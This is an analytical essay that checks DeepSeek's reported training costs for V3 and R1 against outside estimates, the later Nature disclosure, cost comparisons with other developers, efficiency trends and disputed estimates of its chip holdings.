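DeepSeek's reported GPU hours imply that each chip processed 1,543 tokens per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) later provided better evidence that this speed was achievable. It reports that V3's design, run on 1,024 H100s with Nvidia's training software and 8-bit arithmetic, processed 1,412 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU hours, about 9% more than DeepSeek reported for pretraining.

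The replication was imperfect. The engineers forced the router to use all experts equally, which makes the job easier than real training, and the H100 has faster links than the H800. They also used DeepEP, communication software that DeepSeek had released. But the test shows that people outside DeepSeek can run V3's design at about the claimed speed on Hopper chips.

Press tried a third approach, estimating the GPU hours independently of DeepSeek's figure. He put V3's dimensions and the amount of training text into general formulas for the compute needed to train a language model and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming that a chip delivers 300 trillion operations per second, he estimated about 2.5 million GPU hours. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good".

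Some of that agreement is luck, because two of Press's choices push his result in opposite directions. He counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, whereas the 6-FLOP rule counts them as two. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which increases the compute needed for attention, but DeepSeek extended V3 to that length only after pretraining. If the two operations are counted separately and the passages are 4,096 tokens long, his formulas give about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same total that Zhao and colleagues' 250 billion FLOP per token implies. At his assumed speed, the run would then take 3.4 million hours. His method therefore supports DeepSeek's figure to within about a quarter, which is still good for formulas that don't account for DeepSeek's software.

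### Estimating R1's reinforcement learning

R1 was harder because the January paper gave no GPU hours. Epoch AI had to work out the computing from the training procedure, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and learns from how they compare. It estimated the amount of text that the model had to write as

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens = 2.1 trillion tokens.

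Each token takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. Generating it takes 2 for the parameters and roughly another 2 for attention, which is unusually compute-intensive in V3 when answers are long. Training on it takes the other 4. With 37 billion active parameters, the total comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pretraining. If chip utilization were the same as in pretraining, the job would take around 500,000 GPU hours and cost $1 million.

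Several of these inputs were guesses:

- Epoch AI read the 8,000 steps and the average length of 4,000 tokens off charts in the R1 paper.
- The 1,024 questions and 64 answers came from DeepSeekMath, where the model was much smaller. Epoch AI called these the biggest source of uncertainty and said that 512 questions were quite plausible too.
- It assumed, again following DeepSeekMath, that the model learned from each batch of answers only once.
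- It had no data on utilisation during reinforcement learning and borrowed the figure from pretraining.

Epoch AI checked the $1 million estimate against DeepSeek's prices. A customer would have paid about $2.2 million for 2 trillion output tokens at V3's original price of $1.10 per million, and about $600,000 at the discounted price. The estimate falls between the two. Epoch AI also checked that the training could have finished in a reasonable time. Generating 4,000 tokens one after another in each of 8,000 steps takes seven to eight days at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers.

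This estimate covered only R1-Zero. R1 also needed fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI calculated would cost almost nothing, and a second round of reinforcement learning, which the paper described in less detail. Epoch AI considered doubling its estimate to allow for the second round, but kept $1 million as the total because its guess about the number of questions might well be too high.

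### The disclosure in *Nature*

In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, GPU hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| R1-Zero, cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | no separate estimate | $10,000 |
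| Second round, for R1 | no separate estimate | $82,000 |
| Total on top of V3 | about $1 million | $294,000 |

Epoch AI's total for turning V3 into R1 was 3.4 times too high, and its figure for R1-Zero was about five times too high. But its main conclusion was right. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 6% of what pretraining took. Epoch AI had estimated roughly $6 million for V3 and R1 together, and DeepSeek's two figures add up to $5.87 million.

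The estimate was more accurate than its inputs justified. According to the supplement, each step of DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used 32 questions with 16 answers each. DeepSeek calls this a batch of 512, so it measures batch size in answers. If DeepSeekMath did the same, its batch of 1,024 meant 16 questions with 64 answers each, and Epoch AI multiplied by 64 one time too many.

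R1-Zero also used 16 answers per question. If it used 32 questions per step as well, its 10,400 steps produced about 5 million answers, whereas Epoch AI had assumed more than 500 million. But the reported GPU hours were only five times lower than Epoch AI's estimate, so utilisation must have been far lower than Epoch AI assumed. At 4,000 tokens per answer, it would be only about 1%, or somewhat more if the answers were longer on average. Epoch AI had dismissed very low utilisation as unrealistic.

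The supplement suggests why it could be so low. A few very long answers can delay the rest of a batch, even with multi-token prediction to speed them up. The chips also had to unload one model and load another between the stages of each round.

Epoch AI's two large errors mostly cancelled out. If it had read the batch size correctly and changed nothing else, it would have estimated about $16,000 for R1-Zero, which is much further from the truth than $1 million. This makes me doubt that the same method would be as accurate for another model. An outsider can estimate the cost of pretraining fairly reliably because utilisation varies within a narrow range, but utilisation in reinforcement learning can apparently be twenty times lower.

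News reports of the disclosure introduced some errors of their own. Many gave the number of chips as 648. The supplement has "64*8", meaning 64 servers with 8 chips each, and the asterisk probably got lost when people copied the text. DeepSeek's table confirms that the number is 512:

- R1-Zero: 512 chips × 198 hours = 101,376 GPU hours.
- R1: 512 chips × 80 hours = 40,960 GPU hours.
- Fine-tuning data: 5,000 GPU hours.

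These add up to about 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. With 648 chips, the total would be 185,000 hours, or $370,000. The supplement also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours, but only 80 matches the table.

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives the right number of chips but mentions only the 80-hour run, which would have cost about $82,000. It omits the 198 hours spent training R1-Zero, which made up more than two thirds of the total.

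### Did DeepSeek under-report?

After R1's release, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated or misrepresented its training cost. Epoch AI considered this implausible and saw no evidence for it. But when the R1 figure came out in September, The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* still gave estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

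How much the arithmetic helps depends on what DeepSeek is supposed to have falsified. Suppose it told the truth about the training text but hid most of the GPU hours. A run that cost $50 million at $2 an hour would have taken 25 million hours, and by Epoch AI's method its utilisation would have been little more than 2%. Engineers who had written their own communication software are very unlikely to have accepted such low utilisation for a whole pretraining run. A smaller lie would be harder to detect. If the true number of hours was twice the reported one, utilisation was about 11%, which is poor but possible.

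The calculation can't reveal whether DeepSeek understated the amount of training text and the GPU hours by the same factor. If it had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million GPU hours, double the reported figures, utilisation would still be 23%. Every check based on speed would also give the same result, including the comparison with Llama and the test on Nvidia's chips.

Outsiders can catch this only by asking whether V3 is too good for the computing DeepSeek reported. Some sceptics argued that it was, because Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computing and did significantly worse on tests. Epoch AI replied that Llama lacked many of V3's design improvements and that DeepSeek may also have had better data. I find this reasonably convincing, since DeepSeek had been publishing such improvements for a year, but most of the measurements of how much computing they save also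 came from DeepSeek. Epoch AI also considered 14.8 trillion training tokens normal for a model of V3's size, which makes a large amount of unreported computing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Other accusations concerned the type of chip. According to CTV News, US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The type of chip matters a great deal for export controls, but it has very little effect on the cost of the V3 run because both chips do the same amount of arithmetic per hour. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the utilisation which one DeepSeek used.

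Publication in *Nature* did not settle the matter either. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told a *Nature* reporter that peer review "certainly helps verify the validity and usefulness of the model", in an article that Scientific American reprinted. But reviewers normally see a manuscript and can question its authors, and neither gives them access to a company's computing logs. The cost table is in the supplement, which *Nature* published unedited. The $294,000 figure, like the $5.576 million one, is therefore DeepSeek's own count of its GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price.

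## What the $5.6 million figure left out

The $5.6 million figure covered only V3's final training run, so it should not have been compared with everything American companies spend on AI, even if the GPU hours were counted accurately. That comparison led to the claim, which Amodei summarized and rejected, that DeepSeek did for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions".

Much of that gap comes from comparing the cost of one training run with a company's whole development compute budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The $5 billion is roughly 900 times the cost of V3's run, but it is also ten times the cost of OpenAI's own final runs. The same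 mistake would produce a far bigger gap today, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How the caveat got lost

DeepSeek disclosed that the figure excluded earlier research, but readers could easily miss the disclosure. The abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million GPU hours for V3's "full training" and mentions no exclusions. The introduction converts the hours to dollars in a table and says "our total training costs amount to only $5.576M". Only the next sentence excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a model to find out what it contributes.) Anyone who copied only the abstract, the table or the sentence with the total left out the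 exclusion.

This happened even to a specialist writing about the same problem. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter post published before R1's release, warned that the numbers people were citing were "not yet true". Its author added DeepSeek's own sentence after a reader pointed it out, and explained that the complaint was mostly about the public reaction.

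On 31 January Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and said it was like treating one item in a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. They listed research and the cost of owning the hardware among the missing items, but did not mention that DeepSeek had explicitly excluded research from its figure.

A few months later, DeepSeek's own caveat was being presented as a challenge to its figure. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a widely used annual survey, gives V3's cost as "about $6 million". A footnote adds that some reports "have disputed the stated cost", arguing that salaries, capital spending and research would make it much higher. The page links to the V3 report, in which DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded research, so pointing out that omission doesn't contradict DeepSeek's claim. PYMNTS's *AI Cheat Sheet* also mentions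 missing costs and disputed claims together.

Both publications place V3's cost next to a remark by Amodei about training runs costing around $1 billion. Both figures are at least for single runs, but Amodei's are for a generation of models much larger than V3. Taboga later made a better comparison, keeping DeepSeek's statement of what its figure excluded and comparing V3 with other runs from the same period, but his paper did not appear until October 2026.

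### Comparing single runs

Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI to estimate what other developers' final runs cost. They based the estimates on training time and the type, number and utilisation of the chips, and priced the computing at cloud rental rates.

| Model | Year | Estimated cost | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | $3 million | 0.5× |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $79 million | 14× |
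| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $192 million | 34× |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | $41 million | 7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | $170 million | 30× |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | $107 million | 19× |

V3 was also cheap by this standard, but the ratios are far below 900. Some are still too high because the estimates assume higher GPU rental prices than DeepSeek did. The $170 million estimate for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about $5.50 for each of its 30.84 million GPU hours, while DeepSeek assumed $2. At the same hourly price, Llama cost 11 times as much as V3, rather than 30 times. Nobody can make this correction for GPT-4 or Gemini, because their developers have not published GPU hours.

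Carbon emissions can be compared without assuming a GPU rental price, though they depend on how clean the electricity was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 597 tons for V3 and 8,930 tons for Llama 3.1 405B, about 15 times as much.

Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost five to nine times as much as V3. The comparison between R1 and o1 is less certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as much for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for its later training.

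### From the final run to development compute

Before the final run, a developer has to experiment to decide what to train. According to Interconnects, this usually means thousands of runs with small models, so that few ideas fail at full size. Later stages of training also take trial and error. The Interconnects author's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a recipe for a single model, Tülu 3.

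Interconnects guesses that the pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported. At DeepSeek's hourly price, the experiments and the final run would together cost $17 million to $28 million. That total still omits other projects that V3 drew on, such as the reasoning model that supplied some of its training data.

DeepSeek also benefited from research that others had paid for. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 pretraining innovations behind V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. That count may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

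The published experiments behind such innovations are often small. About half of the 36 that Barnett examined for V3 and Llama 3 would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But papers leave out most failed attempts, and many innovations later need much larger tests to show that they still work at scale. Adding up published experiments therefore gives only a lower bound on what developers spent.

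Better evidence came from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used it to estimate how much of each company's development compute went into final training runs:

1. They took spending on development compute from the listing documents. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025.
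2. They matched each total with the models that the company released over a year starting one quarter later, because developers spend the money before a model comes out.
3. They estimated the FLOP in each model's final run and converted them to GPU hours. For pretraining they assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and for reinforcement learning a lower one.
4. They multiplied the hours by a rent of $1.50 to $3 and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values, to see how far the result could move.

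The table below shows the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column divides the $5.87 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together by each company's share. For example, if $5.87 million was 12.3% of the total, the total was $48 million.

| Company | Development compute | Share in final runs | Implied total for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $61 million |
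| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $48 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $26 million |

These shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training total, and Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the budget would still include the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its reported spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

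The article's assumptions about reinforcement learning are also unclear, because it gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. R1-Zero's apparent utilisation of about 1% suggests that the lower range is more realistic. Lower utilisation makes final runs more expensive, which would raise their shares.

The shares are also hard to apply to DeepSeek because they relate all the models a company released in a year to its whole development budget for that year, whereas the $5.87 million covers only V3 and R1. It omits V2, whose pretraining took about 31% as much computing as V3's by the 6-FLOP rule. At the same cost per FLOP, including V2 would add about $1.7 million and raise the range from $26–61 million to $33–78 million. Including DeepSeek's other 2024 models would raise it further.

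Three companies are also too few to show what is normal. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows which of these companies it resembles, so the range only illustrates how much the cost of a final run can leave out. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek's research was cheap, because the calculation depends on the assumption that research costs rise and fall with the cost of the final run.

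Staff and other costs are additional. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* puts hardware at 47% to 67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Estimates based on DeepSeek's suspected chip holdings are much higher than $78 million, and Interconnects put the cost of a year of DeepSeek's operations nearer to $500 million.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

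Algorithmic efficiency had been rising for years before V3, but many people took the model's low cost for a sudden break with the past. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they had started paying attention because the model was Chinese, and "had missed many of the previous steps". In his essay, he guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, faster than the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020.

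Amodei then compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train in that time. Amodei judges that V3 was worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in computing, so by his estimate it could have cost about eight times less without beating the trend. Since Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars, he calls V3 "on-trend at best".

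Eight times V3's cost is $45 million, so the argument works if Sonnet cost no more than that. Without the factor of two for V3 being worse, the limit falls to $22 million, and "a few $10M's" is probably more than that. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much worse V3 was.

*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputes this step. Anthropic had released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the same name. According to the post, Amodei meant the improved version when he said that Sonnet was still better than V3 at tasks such as coding.

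The difference between the two versions could matter a good deal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. The original Sonnet scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97. They then modelled the score as

C = k log F + b,

where C is the capability score, F is the training FLOP and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models of different sizes trained with the same methods have the same b, so comparing them reveals k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. A gap of 0.16 points is then worth exp(0.16 ÷ 0.168), or about 2.6 times the computing. So if the post is right about the version, Anthropic's October upgrade alone could account for Amodei's factor of two. The score is a crude average, though, and Amodei does not say which version he meant.

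Ho and colleagues also estimated that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families give different values of k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. For the models with the best algorithms at each point in time, the central estimate was ninefold a year.

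These rates are somewhat higher than those people used in January 2025. Patel and colleagues cited a rate of fourfold a year and attributed a tenfold rate to Amodei, although he gave a rate of about fourfold in his essay from the same week.

Whether V3 was on trend also depends on which earlier model the comparison starts from. The table shows how much less a model of equal ability should have cost by December 2024 at three of these rates.

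| Earlier model | Months before V3 | V3's actual advantage | Expected at 4× a year | At 6× | At 9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 14× | 11× | 23× | 47× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 11× | 1.8× | 2.1× | 2.5× |

V3 looks fairly ordinary compared with GPT-4. That row compares dollars, so differences in assumed GPU rental prices may inflate V3's advantage, but V3 was also the better model. The second row compares V3 with Llama in GPU hours, and there V3 was far ahead of the trend. Even if efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, the five months between the two models would explain only a fivefold saving.

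Matching a level others have already reached may be faster than advancing the frontier. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold yearly rate, which a commenter considers too high. Even at that rate, five months would give only about a 5.5-fold efficiency gain. Either DeepSeek was unusually efficient or Meta was unusually inefficient, and both are probably true to some extent, since Llama is not a mixture of experts.

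In January, outsiders had good data on Llama but hardly any on Sonnet. Anthropic had not published Sonnet's training cost, and Amodei gave his rough figure only after Nvidia's shares had fallen. People who thought V3 had broken the trend were therefore partly misled by what American companies had not disclosed.

Prices for using models are better documented than training costs, and R1's price did fall outside the usual pattern. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. It falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even at the fastest rate, a model would become only four to five times cheaper in four months. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and was 27 times cheaper than both o1-preview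 and o1, which cost the same.

But most of that difference probably reflects OpenAI's profit margins, and price trends vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. R1's price is therefore weak evidence of its training cost.

### Being first

Being the first company to reach a cost can be an achievement even when the trend predicted that cost. Patel and colleagues expected costs to fall and warned that they might fall another fivefold by the end of 2025, but they also called DeepSeek "unique" for being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. Amodei similarly concedes that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese, which had never happened before, and he considers this geopolitically significant.

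*Anthropic CEO* goes further and proposes two curves, in which open Chinese models are improving faster than closed American ones and may be about to overtake them. DeepSeek did catch up quickly, but that is weak evidence that it could move ahead, because followers can copy published methods, train on the outputs of stronger models and concentrate on ideas they know will work. Epoch AI thinks these advantages can narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but probably not close it, partly because the leaders can also copy the followers.

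The advantage of following other developers explains DeepSeek's capabilities better than it explains its low costs. DeepSeek knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible. But no other developer had published a method for training a model of V3's quality for under $6 million, although some may have had one. Patel and colleagues describe Google's December reasoning model as considerably cheaper to use than R1 but don't give its training cost, so Google may have reached DeepSeek's cost level first without disclosing it.

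## Inputs the papers did not show: chip holdings and other models' outputs

DeepSeek's total chip stock limited how much compute it could use for development, including the experiments that the $5.6 million figure left out. The company has never published the size of that stock. As of January 2025, it had also not said whether it trained its models on the outputs of American models, which would have saved it some of the work that other companies had paid for. Readers of the papers could not measure either input, so they had to rely on estimates and accusations, mostly from people who did not show their evidence.

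### How Hoppers became H100s

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chip holdings began as a social media post. In November 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", and Thompson quoted him in Stratechery two months later. Hopper GPUs include the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China, as well as the H100, which it could not sell there.

Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, gave an interview to CNBC on 23 January 2025, according to TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips*. He said his understanding was that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not talk about them because of export controls (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk, who runs the competing developer xAI, replied to a clip of the interview with the word "Obviously". His reply added no evidence,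 but TipRanks put both men in its headline.

Wang did not say where the number came from. Thompson guessed that it was Patel's post, and the German technology site heise online also suspected that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Nobody has confirmed this, but the matching numbers make it likely. Patel's post was compatible with DeepSeek having bought its chips legally, whereas Wang's version implied that it had smuggled 50,000 of them.

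On 31 January, Patel and colleagues tried to correct the record, writing that 50,000 Hoppers were "not the same as 50,000 H100". They estimated that the stock included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up the rest. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had also bought 10,000 older A100s before the export controls. Heise online added these to the 50,000 Hoppers for a total of 60,000 chips.

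| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until autumn 2022 | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | no | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | yes, in January 2025 | 4,500 |

The last column compares peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia rates at 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and H800, 312 trillion for the A100 and 148 trillion for the H20. By this measure, the 50,000 Hoppers equal about 24,500 H100s, about half the number Wang claimed. The H20 is more useful for running finished models than its arithmetic speed suggests, because its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

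### How firm the estimate is

Patel acknowledged in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that DeepSeek had disclosed only two numbers about this stock, the 10,000 chips from 2021 and the roughly 2,000 it used to train V3. SemiAnalysis estimated the remaining 48,000 or so. For details, Patel and colleagues refer readers to their Accelerator Model, which the firm sells to clients.

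The figure of 10,000 H800s is plausible. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when the H800 was legal. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, 10,000 H800s would be only about 3% of that. This shows only that DeepSeek could have bought them. NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, says in a briefing only that High-Flyer acquired an "unknown number".

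DeepSeek's H20 holdings are less certain. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had orders for "many more" H20s, but did not say how many had arrived. The Georgetown research centre CSET read Patel more cautiously, as saying that DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 Hoppers, half H100s and half H800s, and left out the H20s. Heise online counted all 30,000 H20s as chips DeepSeek could already use.

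According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and the chips were in several places. DeepSeek also needed some of them to serve its customers. The 2,048 chips in the V3 run would be about 4% of 50,000, a share that looks less suspicious when compared with Meta's. Patel said on the podcast that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s after buying more than 400,000 GPUs, which is also about 4%, though Meta uses most of its chips to recommend posts and videos.

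If DeepSeek had 20,000 H100s and H800s and ran them all year, they would provide 175 million GPU hours. V3 took 1.6% of that. Other companies' spending suggests that DeepSeek used $33 million to $78 million worth of development compute, which corresponds to 17 to 39 million GPU hours, or 9% to 22% of the total. Even this cautious chip count leaves room for several times as much research as that range assumes, so it cannot show how much research DeepSeek actually did.

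Thompson tried instead to infer which chips DeepSeek had from the design of V3. He argued that DeepSeek's elaborate workarounds for slow connections "only make sense" on H800s, and that a company with H100s would have used a larger cluster and optimised less. This is good evidence about the chips used to train V3 but much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's other chips, because a company with H100s in one data centre can still train a model on H800s in another.

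Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left the amount of computing out of the R1 paper because the figure "would show that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests". Heise online considered a small data centre even less plausible for R1 than for V3, and mentioned growing speculation that DeepSeek had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In September 2025, DeepSeek said it had used 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster. If that is true, DeepSeek was not hiding a large cluster, and readers should have drawn no conclusion from the missing figure.

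### Whether High-Flyer could have paid

Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The next day, Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) attributed a different estimate, $1.3 billion, to the same SemiAnalysis report.

The lower figure may cover only the 50,000 Hoppers and the higher one all 60,000 chips, since both then come to about $26,000 per chip. But the 10,000 A100s would then have cost $30,000 each, which seems too much for older chips that DeepSeek bought in a cheaper version. SemiAnalysis may instead have revised its estimate.

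Neither $6 million nor $1.3 billion is the cost of developing V3, though Deccan Herald answered its own headline question with "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn". The $1.3 billion would buy every server that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared, and those servers could go on to train other models for years.

High-Flyer's income makes the larger sums hard to believe. Press reports at the time usually described it as managing about $8 billion. Suppose it charged 2% of assets and 20% of profits, which are traditional hedge fund fees, and earned 10% a year. It would then take in

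0.02 × $8 billion + 0.2 × 0.1 × $8 billion = $320 million a year,

before paying its own staff. Servers costing $1.6 billion would use up five years of this income, and operating costs of $944 million another three.

The objection is not decisive. High-Flyer had been buying chips since before the export controls, managed more money in some of those years, and used many of the chips for its own trading. Its owners could also have invested their own money in the funds and kept all the profit on it. DeepSeek may not yet have paid for the H20s on order. Patel called the fund "fantastically profitable" on the podcast but gave no figures.

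He and his colleagues also claimed, more modestly, to be "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. The assumed fees would cover $500 million in less than two years, so this claim fits High-Flyer's income much better. That sum is still about 90 times the reported cost of V3.

### What came out later about the older chips

DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* confirmed one part of the estimate by stating that DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model before training R1-Zero and R1. The supplement does not give the number of A100s or how long they ran. The cost table counts only H800 hours, so the $294,000 excludes these experiments.

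Several people have alleged that DeepSeek has H100s, but the allegation remains unproven. The June 2025 Reuters story about "large volumes" of H100s, which NDTV ran in full as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, is more cautious than that phrase suggests. A senior State Department official said DeepSeek had tried to evade the export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than Wang's 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number.

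These accounts are consistent with Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s if Nvidia meant the chips that trained the published models and the three sources meant other chips DeepSeek owned. They are also compatible with SemiAnalysis's breakdown, since 10,000 H100s would be far fewer than 50,000, but they don't confirm it. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charges alone do not establish that any chips reached DeepSeek.

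The chip count that a House committee gave for DeepSeek was probably SemiAnalysis's estimate rather than independent confirmation of it. The committee, which focuses on competition with China, published an investigation of DeepSeek in April 2025. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), cited reports that DeepSeek had needed more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and added that the company might have got them by circumventing export controls. That number equals the 50,000 Hoppers plus 10,000 A100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. SemiAnalysis was estimating how many chips two companies shared, but the committee presented the total as the number used to develop DeepSeek's AI.

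Nine days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP dropped its caution and wrote in *The Select* (2025) that its report had revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, summarised the report as claiming that DeepSeek was using advanced chips in violation of US export rules. In a later report on China's chip supply, the committee wrote that the April investigation had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from training on restricted Nvidia chips. Someone who found only the later documents could easily mistake them for separate findings, although they all go back to the April investigation.

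A statement that DeepSeek trained its models on "restricted" chips can be true even if it never smuggled any. The United States restricts A100s and H800s today, but High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls, and DeepSeek's H800s were probably legal when they arrived.

Nvidia's sales records would be much better evidence. According to Calcalist, the committee asked Nvidia to name every customer in 11 Asian countries that had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described some of Nvidia's documents in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). But to support the claim about restricted chips, he cited the April report again and quoted no sales record.

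Moolenaar's letter also quotes internal Nvidia reporting that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", but those words match the abstract of DeepSeek's own technical report. Another phrase he attributes to Nvidia's records, about the "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", appears in the report's introduction. Nvidia's staff had evidently copied the published claims, so the records do not confirm the figure or show that anyone at Nvidia had measured the run.

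The letter does describe another input that outsiders could not have measured. Moolenaar writes that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek extensive technical support and helped it train more efficiently. He was arguing for stricter rules on chip sales, so he had an interest in presenting this help as decisive. The passages he quotes do not show how much of V3's efficiency came from it.

### The Blackwell allegations

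From December 2025 the accusations shifted to Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The United States did not allow their sale to China. Nvidia launched Blackwell only in late 2024, and DeepSeek attributes both V3 and R1 to H800s, so these later claims do not help explain either model.

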